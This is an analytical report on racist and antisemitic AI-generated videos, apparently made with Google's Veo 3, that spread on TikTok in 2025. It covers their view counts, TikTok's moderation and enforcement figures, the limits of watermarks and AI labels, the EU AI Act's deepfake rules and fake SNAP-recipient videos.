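# Racist AI videos made with Google's Veo 3 on TikTok in 2025

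## What did Media Matters find, and how firmly is it established?

In the early summer of 2025, people posted short racist and antisemitic videos on TikTok that appeared to be made with Veo 3, a video generator that Google had released a few weeks earlier. Media Matters for America, a progressive non-profit that monitors the media, described two dozen of these videos on 1 July 2025. The most popular had 14.2 million views. TikTok's rules forbid such content, and the company removed the accounts that Media Matters had identified.

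### The generator, the feed and the watchdog

Veo 3, which Google released on 20 May 2025, is an AI model that generates video clips from a written description, called a prompt. Earlier versions of Veo made silent clips. Collins (2025), in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*, announced for Google that the new model could add street noise, birdsong and dialogue between characters, with accurate lip movements. Each clip lasts at most eight seconds, so making a longer video requires joining several together.

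At launch, only business customers and Americans who subscribed to Google's Ultra plan could use the model. The plan cost $250 a month, according to Chris Smith of the technology site BGR. Google later widened access. Its undated product page, *Break the silence with Veo 3*, also offers the model on the lower-tier Pro plan, in more than 70 countries.

TikTok is a short-video app with more than a billion monthly users. Most of what they watch comes through the "For You" feed, which Kaplan, Patel and colleagues describe as the platform's home screen in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*. According to TikTok's published outline, the system gathers a large pool of candidate videos and predicts how likely a particular user is to like, share, comment on or skip each one. It combines these predictions into a single score. The videos with the highest scores go into that user's feed, after a check that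 replaces clips too similar to those next to them. A clip from an obscure account can therefore reach a large audience if the people who see it react to it. TikTok also states that only videos that have passed its moderation enter the pool.

On its *About Us* page, Media Matters dates its founding to May 2004 and describes its task as monitoring and correcting conservative misinformation in the US media. That political purpose is a reason to check its claims, but the findings here depend little on trusting it, because the videos were public, TikTok acted against the accounts, and reporters at two other publications came across similar or identical clips.

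### The videos

Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, by Abbie Richards, describes 24 videos individually. Fourteen target Black people, and seven of those depict Black people as monkeys or chimpanzees. One shows monkeys overrunning a chain restaurant with watermelon and buckets of fried chicken. In another, with 4 million views, a monkey in a pink wig and acrylic nails chats about a warrant for her arrest. A third, with 5.3 million views, shows a police chase that ends when the fleeing car hits a pole and a monkey runs from the driver's seat.

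Most of the other anti-Black clips use human figures. They draw on stereotypes about looting, absent fathers and food, and three turn police violence into a joke. In the most popular video overall, which is one of these three, two white officers are eating doughnuts when one calls out that he has seen a Black person and fires his gun several times.

Some of the monkey clips don't explicitly mention Black people, but the comments make it hard to defend those clips as animal comedy. Under the restaurant clip and one set on a budget airline, Media Matters found viewers writing as though they were looking at Black people. One such comment had more than 2,000 likes.

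The other ten videos concern several groups. Two are about Jews. In one, a crowd of Orthodox men rolls downhill after a piece of gold, and in the other, which had a million views, a man films a cheerful video diary in a Nazi concentration camp. Two present South Asians as dirty, and one shows an Asian man at a chain restaurant offering customers dog and cat meat. The remaining five, in English and Spanish, are about immigrants and protesters. Some mock Latin American immigrants as idle or ungrateful, and two joke about driving a vehicle into a crowd of demonstrators. Bigfoot, the ape-like creature of North American folklore, appears in three of the 24 videos, once in a Border Patrol vest, once driving a car among protesters, and once in a Ku Klux Klan robe, chasing a Black man.

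### Thirty-two million views

Richards gives a view count for 19 of the 24 videos. Grouped by target, the figures come out like this:

| Target | Videos described | Videos with a view count | Views (millions) | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 14 | 12 | 29.64 | 92% |
| South Asians | 2 | 1 | 1.20 | 4% |
| Jews | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 3% |
| Immigrants and protesters | 5 | 4 | 0.22 | 1% |
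| Other Asians | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 1% |
| All | 24 | 19 | 32.27 | 100% (rounded) |

The total of about 32 million views is real, but most of it comes from three videos. The clip of the two police officers had 14.2 million views, or 44% of the total. Together with the clips of the police chase and the monkey in the pink wig, it accounts for 23.5 million views, or 73%. The mean is 1.7 million views per video, while the median is 383,300.

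If the same clip was made with Veo 3, it was at most 42 days old when the article appeared, so it averaged at least 338,000 views a day.

The phrase "millions of views" therefore fits only a handful of anti-Black videos. The four clips about immigrants and protesters that have a view count drew 222,300 views combined, less than 1% of the total. Their content is no milder (two of them are the ones about running people over), but there is little evidence that a mass audience saw them.

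All these numbers count views rather than viewers, so one person who watched a clip five times may be counted more than once. Media Matters also did not break the views down by source. Given how TikTok works, most probably came from the For You feed, but some may have come from shared links, searches or visits to an account's page.

### Were the clips made with Veo 3?

Media Matters hedged on this point. Its subtitle has Google's generator "seemingly" in use, and the word recurs in the text. The grounds were as follows. Every video ran for no more than eight seconds, or consisted of several clips that each stayed within that limit. In addition, each video showed at least one of three further signs:

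- a "Veo" mark in the corner of the picture
- a hashtag, caption or username that referred to Veo 3 or to AI
- visible flaws typical of AI video, such as gibberish lettering, distorted shapes or events that defy physics

Media Matters joined these three signs with "and/or", so a clip could qualify on any one of them. A clip with the mark, a Veo 3 hashtag and garbled shop signs is a strong case. A clip that qualifies only on its length and garbled signs is weaker, because that combination fits other companies' generators just as well. So does a caption that mentions only "AI". Richards did not say which video showed which signs, so readers cannot tell the strong cases from the weak ones.

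The eight-second limit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Longer videos passed the test if no single piece exceeded eight seconds, and a lot of ordinary edited footage would pass too. The limit would point strongly to Veo 3 if the investigators collected racist AI videos of every length and then noticed that all of them kept to it. But if they looked for videos that resembled Veo's output, the limit was part of the search, and finding it in the results would prove little. It is unclear from the article which they did.

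Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025), a fact-check from a Hong Kong project, had addressed the reliability of the Veo mark two weeks earlier in a harmless case. It examined an eight-second clip, with the Veo mark in the corner, in which a television reporter in a yellow raincoat watches a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole. The fact-checkers did not rely on the mark, because anyone with editing software can add a logo to a genuine video. They traced the clip to what was probably its original poster, whose caption of 13 June mentioned Veo 3. A Google image search indicated that the picture was made with Google's AI, although the same method failed on some other attempts. Finally, they ran a screen capture through the SynthID Detector, which looks for the invisible watermark Google embeds in everything Veo produces, and it found the watermark.

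That last test would have provided the strongest evidence of the TikTok videos' origin, but Media Matters did not report running it. Google had announced the detector on the same day as Veo 3, and early testers, including Annie Lab, had access to it by mid-June.

Still, the doubts are more about individual clips than the general picture. It is hard to see why many separate users would add a Veo logo to racist videos they had made with something else. Characters also speak in most of the 24 videos, which suggests Veo 3 because speech was the feature that set it apart from Google's earlier models, though an editor can dub a silent clip. Veo 3 probably produced most of the videos, but nobody has shown that it produced all of them, so the word "seemingly" is appropriate.

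Other outlets repeated the finding without this caution. Two days after the article appeared, Gülen (2025), in *Google's Veo 3 AI is generating racist TikToks*, wrote that Media Matters had identified the clips as Veo 3 creations by the watermark in the corner, supplemented on some clips by hashtags and usernames. This account dropped the "and/or", which had left open the possibility that some clips had no watermark. Tech Issues Today likewise wrote of videos with clear Veo 3 watermarks.

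### How common were such videos?

The Media Matters article does not estimate how common the racist videos were, and its evidence could not support an estimate. Richards did not give the search terms, the collection period, or the rule for which videos to include. The article refers to "many" and "several" videos but gives no total, and it does not say how many accounts posted them. Without that count, readers can't tell whether many people had taken up the trend, as twenty-four videos from twenty-four accounts would suggest, or a few people had found a profitable formula, as the same number from three accounts would suggest. The article also does not report what share of AI videos on TikTok were racist, or what share of For You feeds showed one.

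As a result, the 32 million views are only a minimum. Five of the described videos have no view count, and there may have been any number that Media Matters never saw. TikTok says it has more than a billion monthly users, so the minimum is at most about one view for every thirty users. The selection probably favors popular videos, since widely viewed clips are the easiest to find and the most worth reporting. The median of 383,300 views therefore shouldn't be treated as typical of racist AI videos, most of which may have been watched by very few people.

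The article asked whether videos of this kind were on TikTok and drawing large audiences, and 24 examples are plenty to show that they were. One video drew 14.2 million views, which alone shows that TikTok's rules had failed at least once on a large scale.

### Instagram, YouTube and the "bigfoot" videos

The technology magazine WIRED was following a related trend, and other outlets quickly picked up its findings. Bigfoot had been a stock character in Veo 3 videos almost from the start. Smith included a bigfoot clip in his early round-up of what the model could do, and users soon had the creature talking into a phone camera like an influencer. BET's *Racist AI Trend*, which summarises WIRED's reporting, notes that Google used bigfoot video diaries in advertisements for the feature. Nothing suggests that the advertisements were racist, but they do show that Google wanted people to try the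 format.

Some users then turned the character into the "bigfoot baddie," a caricature of Black women. She is an ape-like figure with a wig and acrylic nails who speaks in an exaggerated version of African American English. In one clip with over a million views on Instagram, she says she may have to go on the run over a false report about her child's father. According to BET, one of the most popular Instagram accounts of this type had five videos with more than a million views each within a month of its first post.

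Black Enterprise's *AI Videos Of Black Women Displayed As ‘Bigfoot Baddies’ Go Viral* reports that the videos appeared on TikTok as well as Instagram, and describes other videos that show Black men as chimpanzees on a boat, fishing for fried chicken. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told WIRED that the images had a precedent in the slavery era, when illustrators exaggerated Black people's features to make them look primitive. The Root, a Black American news site, also reported on the caricature.

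The monkey with 4 million views in Richards's article closely matches the TikTok findings, with the same pink wig, the same nails and the same kind of joke about trouble with the law. Two newsrooms found the same template by different routes, so it is unlikely that Media Matters had merely picked out a few unusually successful videos. The match also means that the template was not limited to TikTok.

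According to Gülen, The Verge, another technology publication, found that some of the videos Media Matters had described were also on YouTube, with fewer views. The same video could evidently draw millions of views on one platform and far fewer on another, and deleting a TikTok account did not remove copies elsewhere.

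## What did TikTok do, and did the videos stop?

On 2 July 2025, the day after Media Matters published its article, TikTok said it had removed the accounts behind the videos. Similar videos kept appearing. In October, British reporters found racist AI videos on TikTok with a combined total of almost 8.5 million views, and a few of these carried what looked like a Veo mark.

### TikTok's rules

TikTok bans hate speech and removes what it finds. The guidelines it released in April 2024, which were still in force when the videos spread, banned "explicit or implicit content that attacks a protected group" (TikTok, 2024). Under a separate, milder rule, TikTok could leave a video online but keep it out of the For You feed if it demeaned a group only indirectly. Roth's article for The Verge, *Racist videos made with AI are going viral on TikTok*, quotes a firmer wording, under which TikTok "will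 not recommend" content with negative stereotypes about a protected group.

The word "implicit" matters for the monkey videos because some of them never mention Black people. A clip about fried chicken or absent fathers is arguably a stereotype rather than an attack, so TikTok might have been entitled to leave it up, but it still should not have recommended the clip. Which rule a moderator would have applied therefore makes little difference for the videos with millions of views.

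TikTok replaced these guidelines with more specific ones on 13 September 2025. The new text is attached to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with California's attorney general. It lists comparing people to animals as a form of dehumanization and bans minimizing the Holocaust or portraying a protected group as criminals. Immigration status counts as a protected attribute. Demeaning stereotypes may stay online, but only for adults and outside the For You feed.

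### The July bans

TikTok spokesperson Ariane de Selliers told The Verge that the company had removed the accounts it identified in the Media Matters article, and had banned many of them before the article was published. Digital Watch's *TikTok struggles to stop the spread of hateful AI videos* reports that over half had been banned by then.

This is compatible with the view counts, because videos can collect many views before a ban takes them offline. At its average pace, the most popular clip would have had about ten million views by the time of a ban after 30 days. De Selliers didn't give any dates, or say how many accounts there were or whether TikTok had banned the early ones for these particular videos.

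TikTok's California filing describes how the company moderated videos in the second half of 2025. Software scans the images, sound and text of each video before it goes online. It automatically removes only the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity, and passes other suspicious videos to human moderators. It may also send them a video because it has drawn many views. If TikTok worked the same way in June, a moderator should have reviewed a clip with 14.2 million views. Either no moderator reviewed it, the review came late, or the moderator left it up.

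The software probably had few signs of hate speech to detect. Much of it checks for hate symbols, listed words and material similar to earlier violations, and a newly generated clip of a monkey in a wig may contain none of these. The insult works only if the viewer recognizes the stereotype. TikTok was starting to use language models, which are better at judging context, but the filing does not give their success rate on hate speech.

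Even after TikTok removes a video, the person who posted it can often keep posting. Each violation adds a strike to the account, and TikTok can permanently ban an account that gets enough strikes within one policy area. Strikes expire after 90 days. TikTok can also ban an account immediately for a severe violation, such as promoting violence, or if the account exists only to break the rules.

### What reporters found in October

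The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025), published on 16 October, covers mostly British material. Many of the videos show violence against migrants in small boats. In one, with almost half a million views, soldiers on a beach fire at a dinghy out at sea. In another, a dinghy explodes in a soldier's crosshairs while a pop song plays. Three videos have realistic news anchors voicing racist views. The most popular video had nearly 4 million views, close to half the total views. In it, a white man with a megaphone tells South Asian people on an approaching boat that they can come in only if they promise to wear deodorant.

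TikTok removed 23 videos after the reporters got in touch, and permanently banned what it called "multiple accounts".

The evidence linking these videos to Veo is weaker than in July. Five videos appeared to carry the Veo mark, and in most cases the Bureau could not tell which tool the creator had used. OpenAI had released Sora 2, a rival video generator, the month before, but the Bureau did not identify any racist videos made with it.

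The findings show that racist AI videos could still reach a mass audience on TikTok three months after the company dealt with the accounts in the Media Matters article. They don't show that the people TikTok banned in July had come back, as the targets were different and the country was mostly different too. Some of the videos may already have been online at the time of the July bans, since the reporters looked at posts from the previous five months.

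### How the creators made money

Eleven of the accounts that had posted racist AI videos also had active listings on TikTok Shop, the app's built-in store. Its affiliate program lets creators list other sellers' products and earn a commission on each purchase, usually up to 20%.

The products had little to do with the videos. The account with the clip of soldiers firing listed iPhone accessories and walkie-talkies, and the one with the megaphone clip listed energy drinks, creatine and air-fryer liners. The videos were presumably meant to attract viewers, some of whom would then look at the shop. Beatriz Lopes Buarque, who studies the far right online at the London School of Economics, told the Bureau that watching such a video to the end is enough for TikTok's algorithm to recommend more of the same. So a creator benefits from appalled viewers as well as approving ones, provided they keep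 watching.

It is unclear how much anyone earned. TikTok said three of the accounts had generated sales, but the Bureau gives no amounts, and the other eight had apparently sold nothing through their listings. Some creators had other sources of income. CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, pays for popular templates, and some accounts sold online courses on making viral content.

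The reporters separately found shops selling clothes with anti-immigrant slogans. One had sold more than 200 items for almost £3,500, which suggests there was demand for them. The Bureau does not connect that shop to the AI videos.

Greg Zakowicz, an e-commerce adviser, guessed that platforms would rather let some bad content through than block legitimate sellers by mistake. Platforms may plausibly have that incentive, but nothing in the investigation shows that TikTok moderated sellers more gently than other users.

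### What the 99% figure measures

TikTok told the Bureau that it removes 99% of violating content before any user reports it. That seems hard to reconcile with the 23 videos it removed only after reporters contacted it.

TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* defines proactive removal as identifying and removing a video before someone reports it. Kieran Maynard's *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, an independent dataset built from these reports, describes the proactive removal rate as a share of the videos that TikTok removed. The rate therefore excludes videos that break the rules and stay up.

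Suppose that users post 1,000 hateful videos:

- TikTok finds 594 of them itself and removes them.
- It removes another 6 after users report them.
- The other 400 stay online.

TikTok has removed 600 of the 1,000 hateful videos, or 60%, and 400 are still online. It removed 594 of the 600 before anyone reported them, so its proactive rate is 99%. That rate doesn't count videos left online, so it would still be 99% if 4,000 had stayed up instead of 400.

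Views don't affect the rate either. If one of the 594 videos had reached five million people before TikTok found it, it would count the same as a video that nobody saw. The For You feed may push the rate up, because it shows a clip to the people most likely to enjoy it, who are unlikely to report it.

TikTok reported in its California filing that over 96% of the content its automated systems removed in 2024 had no views. This is a better measure of prevention, but it covers only automated removals, and the clips that spread in 2025 were not stopped before people saw them.

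### TikTok's figures for late 2025

Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* give TikTok's worldwide enforcement totals for the second half of 2025. These totals cover every kind of violation, not only hate speech.

| | July–September 2025 | October–December 2025 |
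|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 204.5 million | 175.3 million |
| Share of all uploads | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Removed before a report | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Removed within 24 hours of posting | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| Reinstated after review | 9.0 million | 8.4 million |

About 10.6 million of the videos TikTok removed in the third quarter, or 5.2%, stayed up for more than a day, which is long enough for a popular clip to reach a large audience. The reinstated videos show that stricter moderation also risks removing videos that should stay up.

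In April 2026, TikTok published figures specifically on hate speech in the European Union, under an EU code of conduct on illegal hate speech. In the second half of 2025, it received 56,549 user reports of such content, covering 30,128 separate items, including videos, comments, livestreams and ads. TikTok took a median of 3.05 hours to act, according to Social Media Today. Of the content TikTok removed under its hate-speech rules, 96.3% came down before a user reported it, a figure also given in Global Dating Insights' *TikTok Publishes First Report on EU Hate Speech Removal*.

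So TikTok is somewhat worse at finding hate speech unprompted than at finding violations in general. But it has improved a good deal since the first quarter of 2021, when it put the equivalent figure for hateful videos worldwide at 67%. Like the 99%, the 96.3% excludes anything TikTok never removed.

The California filing contains no hate-speech figures for the United States, where most of the July videos were set. The state's law originally required companies to report on categories such as hate speech, but federal courts found those provisions unconstitutional.

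TikTok's moderation looks less effective when tested on content that outsiders have found. In November and December 2025, expert organizations in the EU reported posts that they considered illegal hate speech and tracked the platforms' responses. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) records 362 notices to TikTok, of which 241 were valid. TikTok removed 83.8% of the content reported through designated channels and 67.7% of that reported through ordinary ones.

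Some of what stayed up may have been lawful. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) notes that most of the platforms, including TikTok, disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors. The test did not single out AI-made content.

Both news reports on the EU figures also say that TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. This figure seems to come from the Commission's test, where it applies to the designated channels, so it doesn't measure how TikTok handles reports from ordinary users.

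### Findings from 2026

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* provides the most direct evidence on whether such videos continued. The non-profit, which tracks antisemitism on social media, collected 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 and confirmed that they were antisemitic. Together they had over 30 million views. About 110 were on TikTok, which had removed 88.2% of them, compared with 67% for Meta, 28.1% for YouTube and 20% for X.

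Unlike TikTok's 99%, CyberWell's removal rate includes the posts that stayed online, about 13 on TikTok. But it doesn't measure how quickly posts were removed, and CyberWell warns that posts inciting or glorifying violence often drew hundreds of thousands or millions of views before the platforms removed them. The posts that stayed online tended to rely on jokes, coded language or a "satire" tag.

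CyberWell found that 98.4% of the posts dated from June 2025 or later, and Veo 3 had been released shortly before then. The timing suggests a link, but the dataset includes posts made with any AI tool, so it isn't a count of Veo videos. It also isn't a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate how common such posts were.

A BBC investigation in March 2026 looked at a different use of racial caricature. Atlanta Black Star's *Investigation Exposes AI Scammers Hijacking Real Women’s Bodies And Creating Black ‘Caricatures’* describes roughly 60 accounts, most of them on Instagram, that used sexualized AI-generated Black women to advertise explicit content on other sites. One account had put an AI-generated Black face on a real Malaysian model's body. TikTok deleted 20 accounts. OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* (2026),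 an entry in an AI incident database, also reports that TikTok removed around 20 accounts and says the BBC worked with a group called Riddance.

Neither account of the investigation mentions Veo. In its reply to the BBC, TikTok cited its rules against using people's likenesses without permission and against promoting sexual services, but did not mention hate speech.

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, set up accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages from 13 to 40, and had an AI model classify a sample of the videos they received. When the accounts scrolled without looking for anything in particular, in December 2025 and January 2026, the model classified between about 23% and 48.6% of the videos as harmful, depending on the country and age.

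These rates combine 13 kinds of harm, of which sexually suggestive material was the largest, so they can't be used as a rate of hate speech. The labels recorded the type of harm but not whether a video was AI-made, so the audit provides no evidence about Veo. A breakdown by type would also be unreliable, because the model and the human annotators agreed on the main type of harm only 29% of the time.

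## Why did watermarks and AI labels not solve the problem?

Google put an invisible watermark in every Veo 3 clip. From 30 May 2025, it also put the word "Veo" in the corner of many clips. TikTok's published methods for labelling AI videos did not rely on either mark. Better labelling would have helped people who mistook a clip for real footage, but it would have done little about the racist videos that were openly artificial, because their viewers already knew AI had made them.

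### From Veo 3 to the TikTok feed

Only some Veo 3 clips had the visible watermark, depending on their date and the user's subscription. Clips from the first ten days had none. Then Google's *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries, and to more users* (2025) announced the mark for all videos except those made in Flow, the company's filmmaking tool, by subscribers to Ultra, Google's most expensive plan. Google's help page for Flow confirms that Pro subscribers' clips had the mark and Ultra subscribers' clips did not. A missing mark therefore did not show that a video came from another generator.

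SynthID, the invisible watermark, had no such exception. It is part of the video itself, so it can survive changes that destroy the file's metadata, as it did in Annie Lab's screen capture. But viewers can't see it, and in mid-2025 most of them had no way to check for it.

A third kind of mark, Content Credentials, is a signed record in a file's metadata of how the file was made. It follows an industry standard, C2PA, so other companies' software can read it. Veo 3 clips probably did not carry Content Credentials in mid-2025, since Google's announcement and help page list SynthID and the visible watermark but not Content Credentials. *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (The Star, 2025), a reprint of a New York Times article from December, reports that Veo's output contained invisible metadata by then but doesn't specify which type. Google's videos certainly had Content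 Credentials by September 2026, because *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports finding them in a test file from Gemini, Google's AI app.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of June 2025, TikTok gave two examples of when it might label a video automatically: the creator had used TikTok's own AI effects, or the file had Content Credentials attached. A Veo 3 clip without Content Credentials met neither condition.

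In August 2026, TikTok still did not list SynthID among its methods for detecting AI content. An upload test the following month suggests that it doesn't use the watermark, or at least not reliably. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted two images that contained SynthID but were made with OpenAI's and Runway's tools rather than Google's, and TikTok labelled neither. Both images also had Content Credentials, which TikTok did claim to read, so it was missing some of those too.

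Labeling then depended on the person posting the video. TikTok required creators to disclose AI content that showed realistic-looking scenes or people, but they could use a caption, sticker or hashtag instead of its official label. Stanusch and colleagues found that such disclosures were often far down in a long description, where users saw them only after tapping to expand the text. A creator who added "#AI" to a racist clip may therefore have satisfied the rule without any label appearing on the video. A clip of a monkey in a wig talking about an arrest warrant arguably wasn't realistic enough for the rule to apply.

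Reposting weakened the signals further. In a 2025 Washington Post test listed in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials on an uploaded AI video. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals, although Google's detector still worked. TikTok did better than its rivals in one way, because when it labelled a post, it recorded the label in the downloaded copy's metadata.

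| | On Veo 3 clips in mid-2025 | Could viewers see it? | Named by TikTok as a basis for automatic labels | After download from a platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible "Veo" watermark | Yes from 30 May, except on Ultra subscribers' clips from Flow | Yes | No | Remains unless someone crops or erases it |
| SynthID | Yes | No, only with a detector | No | Remained in the 2026 test |
| Content Credentials | Probably not | No, only with software that reads them | Yes | Mostly stripped in the 2026 test |

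### How often did platforms label AI content?

AI Forensics, the research group behind the Stanusch study, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, ranging from #trump to #health, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and only around half of those had a label or another disclosure. Because the sample came from search results, it doesn't show how much AI content people saw in their For You feeds.

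Most of the disclosures came from creators. A follow-up, AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts*, examined 354 TikTok accounts that posted AI content almost exclusively, including some racist and antisemitic material. The accounts had more than 4.5 billion views in total and left about half of their AI posts unlabelled. AI Forensics estimated that TikTok was labelling less than 1.38% of the AI content. Labelling in the summer of 2025 therefore relied almost entirely on creators' honesty and worked poorly against those who wanted to deceive viewers.

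Two later audits tested automatic labelling by uploading AI content and checking whether platforms labelled it. In March 2026 the news site Indicator posted images and videos from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools on five platforms. TikTok labelled about a third of them, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary, and YouTube about half. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that labelling depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload.

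Some of these failures happened because TikTok was not checking the type of metadata that Meta used to mark its AI images, according to *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news photographs. TikTok seems to have fixed this, since it labelled Meta's image in the September test.

That test used 17 files from ten tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues asked each tool for a hyperrealistic person walking down a street, posted the files from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. TikTok labelled 10 of the 17, including six of the eight videos. Instagram labelled 14 and X labelled seven. YouTube, which took only the videos, labelled five of the eight. All four platforms labelled every file from Gemini. So an unaltered Google clip uploaded to TikTok probably gets a label now, which was much less likely in June 2025.

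The same researchers found worse results among posts that were already circulating. They searched the four platforms for words such as "police", "war" and "migrants", and annotated 400 of the posts by hand. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. There were too few deepfakes on each platform to rank the platforms by labelling rate.

The two results probably differ partly because the test files came straight from the generator with their signals intact, whereas ordinary users edit clips, join them together and repost other people's copies. Some users remove the marks on purpose, and companies now sell tools for doing so. Labels also sometimes appear only after thousands or even millions of people have watched a video.

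### Viewers who already knew

Many of the videos in the July article were openly AI-generated, and the captions on three of them made this part of the joke. The budget-airline clip's caption presented it as the AI's answer to a question about the average flight. The police-chase clip had a joke about AI getting out of hand, and a third clip had a question about what AI was trying to say.

Some viewers went further and wrote as if the AI were an impartial observer that had confirmed the stereotype. Media Matters found a popular comment under the airline clip saying that even AI was tired of Black people. Another viewer wrote that AI had only just arrived and was already tired of them.

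A text-to-video model generates what a user asks for. Nobody has published the prompts, and a vague one may have left some of the details to Veo, but people chose the subjects, selected the clips and wrote the captions. An AI label would not have corrected these commenters, because they already knew the video was AI-generated but misunderstood what that proved. For them, a label might even have strengthened the joke by confirming that a machine had made the picture.

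Media Matters pointed out that hateful messages don't have to look real to reinforce racist beliefs, and that anti-Black cartoons have a long history in the United States. TikTok's ban on hate speech covers such material with or without a label, so the relevant question for these clips was whether TikTok removed them.

### The EU rules on deepfakes

EU law has the same gap. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide AI generators to put machine-readable marks on their output. It also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to visibly disclose that the content is artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which may cover a large share of TikTok users, though presumably not those who post videos to sell goods.

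Under the Act, a picture, recording or video made or altered with AI is a deepfake if it resembles "existing" people, things, places or events and could lead someone to take it for the real thing. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2026, "existing" includes people and events that could plausibly exist, so the content need not depict a real individual. Content that defies nature generally falls outside the definition. So does a cartoon-like drawing, because it doesn't closely resemble the real thing.

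Rijsbosch and colleagues turned the guidelines into rules for their annotators, with examples. Elephants driving cars and mice arguing in human language do not count as deepfakes. By that standard, a monkey that chats about its probation officer or runs from the driver's seat after a police chase does not count either, even if it looks photorealistic. The clip of monkeys overrunning a restaurant is harder to classify, since loose animals could do some of what it shows.

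Several of the clips with human figures would probably fall under the visible disclosure rule. One shows a plausible scene of a Black man carrying a television out of a looted store. The clip of the two police officers is absurd, but the guidelines also cover improbable and staged events if they look real enough. The rule is therefore most likely to miss the videos that depict Black people as animals, which are among the most dehumanizing. Where it applies, a creator can comply by adding a notice and leaving the video up.

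The rule was designed to address deception, not racism, so this limit isn't a drafting error. Some racist AI videos do deceive people, however.

### The fake food-stamp interviews

In late October 2025, a US government shutdown threatened payments from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which helps about 41 million Americans buy food. AI videos depicting recipients, mostly as Black women, began to spread. HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online* describes clips of women shouting at cashiers, stealing groceries and boasting about benefits for children by several fathers. Many of the videos appeared to come from OpenAI's Sora rather than Veo.

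A 15-second clip on TikTok showed a woman telling a television reporter that she sold $2,000 of her monthly food stamps for cash. Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*, traced it to a post of 28 October on an account devoted to invented scenarios. The post had an "AI-generated" notice and the hashtag #AI, but copies on other platforms lacked the notice.

The clip apparently had a visible watermark too. *Racist Influencers Using OpenAI's Sora to Make it Look Like Poor People*, a Futurism article reposted on a web forum, reports that a clip with the same dialogue was clearly marked with the Sora logo and had nearly 500,000 views on TikTok.

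These measures had little effect. The New York Times analyzed more than 3,000 comments on the TikTok video, using AI tools to help classify them, and found that nearly two-thirds of commenters responded as if the interview were real. Hundreds called the woman a criminal, some in openly racist terms. The figure is too high to dismiss, even though a few commenters may have been playing along and people who comment are not typical of those who watch.

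404 Media's *Real footage combined with AI slop about DC is creating a disinformation mess on TikTok* describes a Veo clip from the same year, a fake news report about a clean-up of Washington that had 146,000 views and Google's mark in the corner. The reporter had to scroll past many comments thanking President Trump and the police before finding one that pointed out the video was fake. A small mark is easy to miss on a phone, and someone who has never heard of Veo would not know what it means.

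Professional journalists also mistook AI videos for real ones. On 31 October, Fox News Digital quoted several TikTok videos as genuine in an article with a headline about SNAP recipients threatening to ransack stores. TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries' Complaints* reports that Fox then rewrote the article to focus on the spread of AI videos and added an editor's note admitting the error. Fox later took the article down.

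It is not clear whether the clips that Fox quoted had visible watermarks. Fox first took AI-generated people for real ones, and its correction also seems to have been wrong. According to HuffPost, a woman who said taxpayers were responsible for her children was real, and someone had edited her video to hide that she was joking. Wilkins notes in *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People* that the rewritten article kept a nearly identical quote but described the video as apparently AI-generated. If this was the same video, the correction mislabeled a real woman as AI-generated.

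A label that people notice can help, but it may not undo the effect of the video. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments with 673 participants in total (*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 2026). In the second, people watched a video in which a fictional official appeared to admit to a bribe. Some first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which noise covered the incriminating words.

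Without a warning, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake judged the man guilty on the basis of the video. The specific warning reduced this to 47.1%, still well above the 10.4% in the control group. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the remaining effect. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who read the warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to find the man guilty.

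The official was an invented character, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have treated his confession as part of the story they had been asked to judge. The researchers also measured beliefs about one person's guilt rather than attitudes to a racial group, so their percentages can't be applied to the TikTok videos. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* does include an anecdote consistent with their findings, about a user who recognized a SNAP video as fake but still urged others to share it because it supported what the user already believed about fraud.

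Labelling only some videos may also mislead viewers. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels made people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that had no label. This is a concern because two-thirds of the deepfakes in their own sample were unlabelled.

### What the visible mark was good for

The "Veo" watermark helped investigators more than viewers. Media Matters and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism both used it to link videos to Google, and reporters can spot it without special access.

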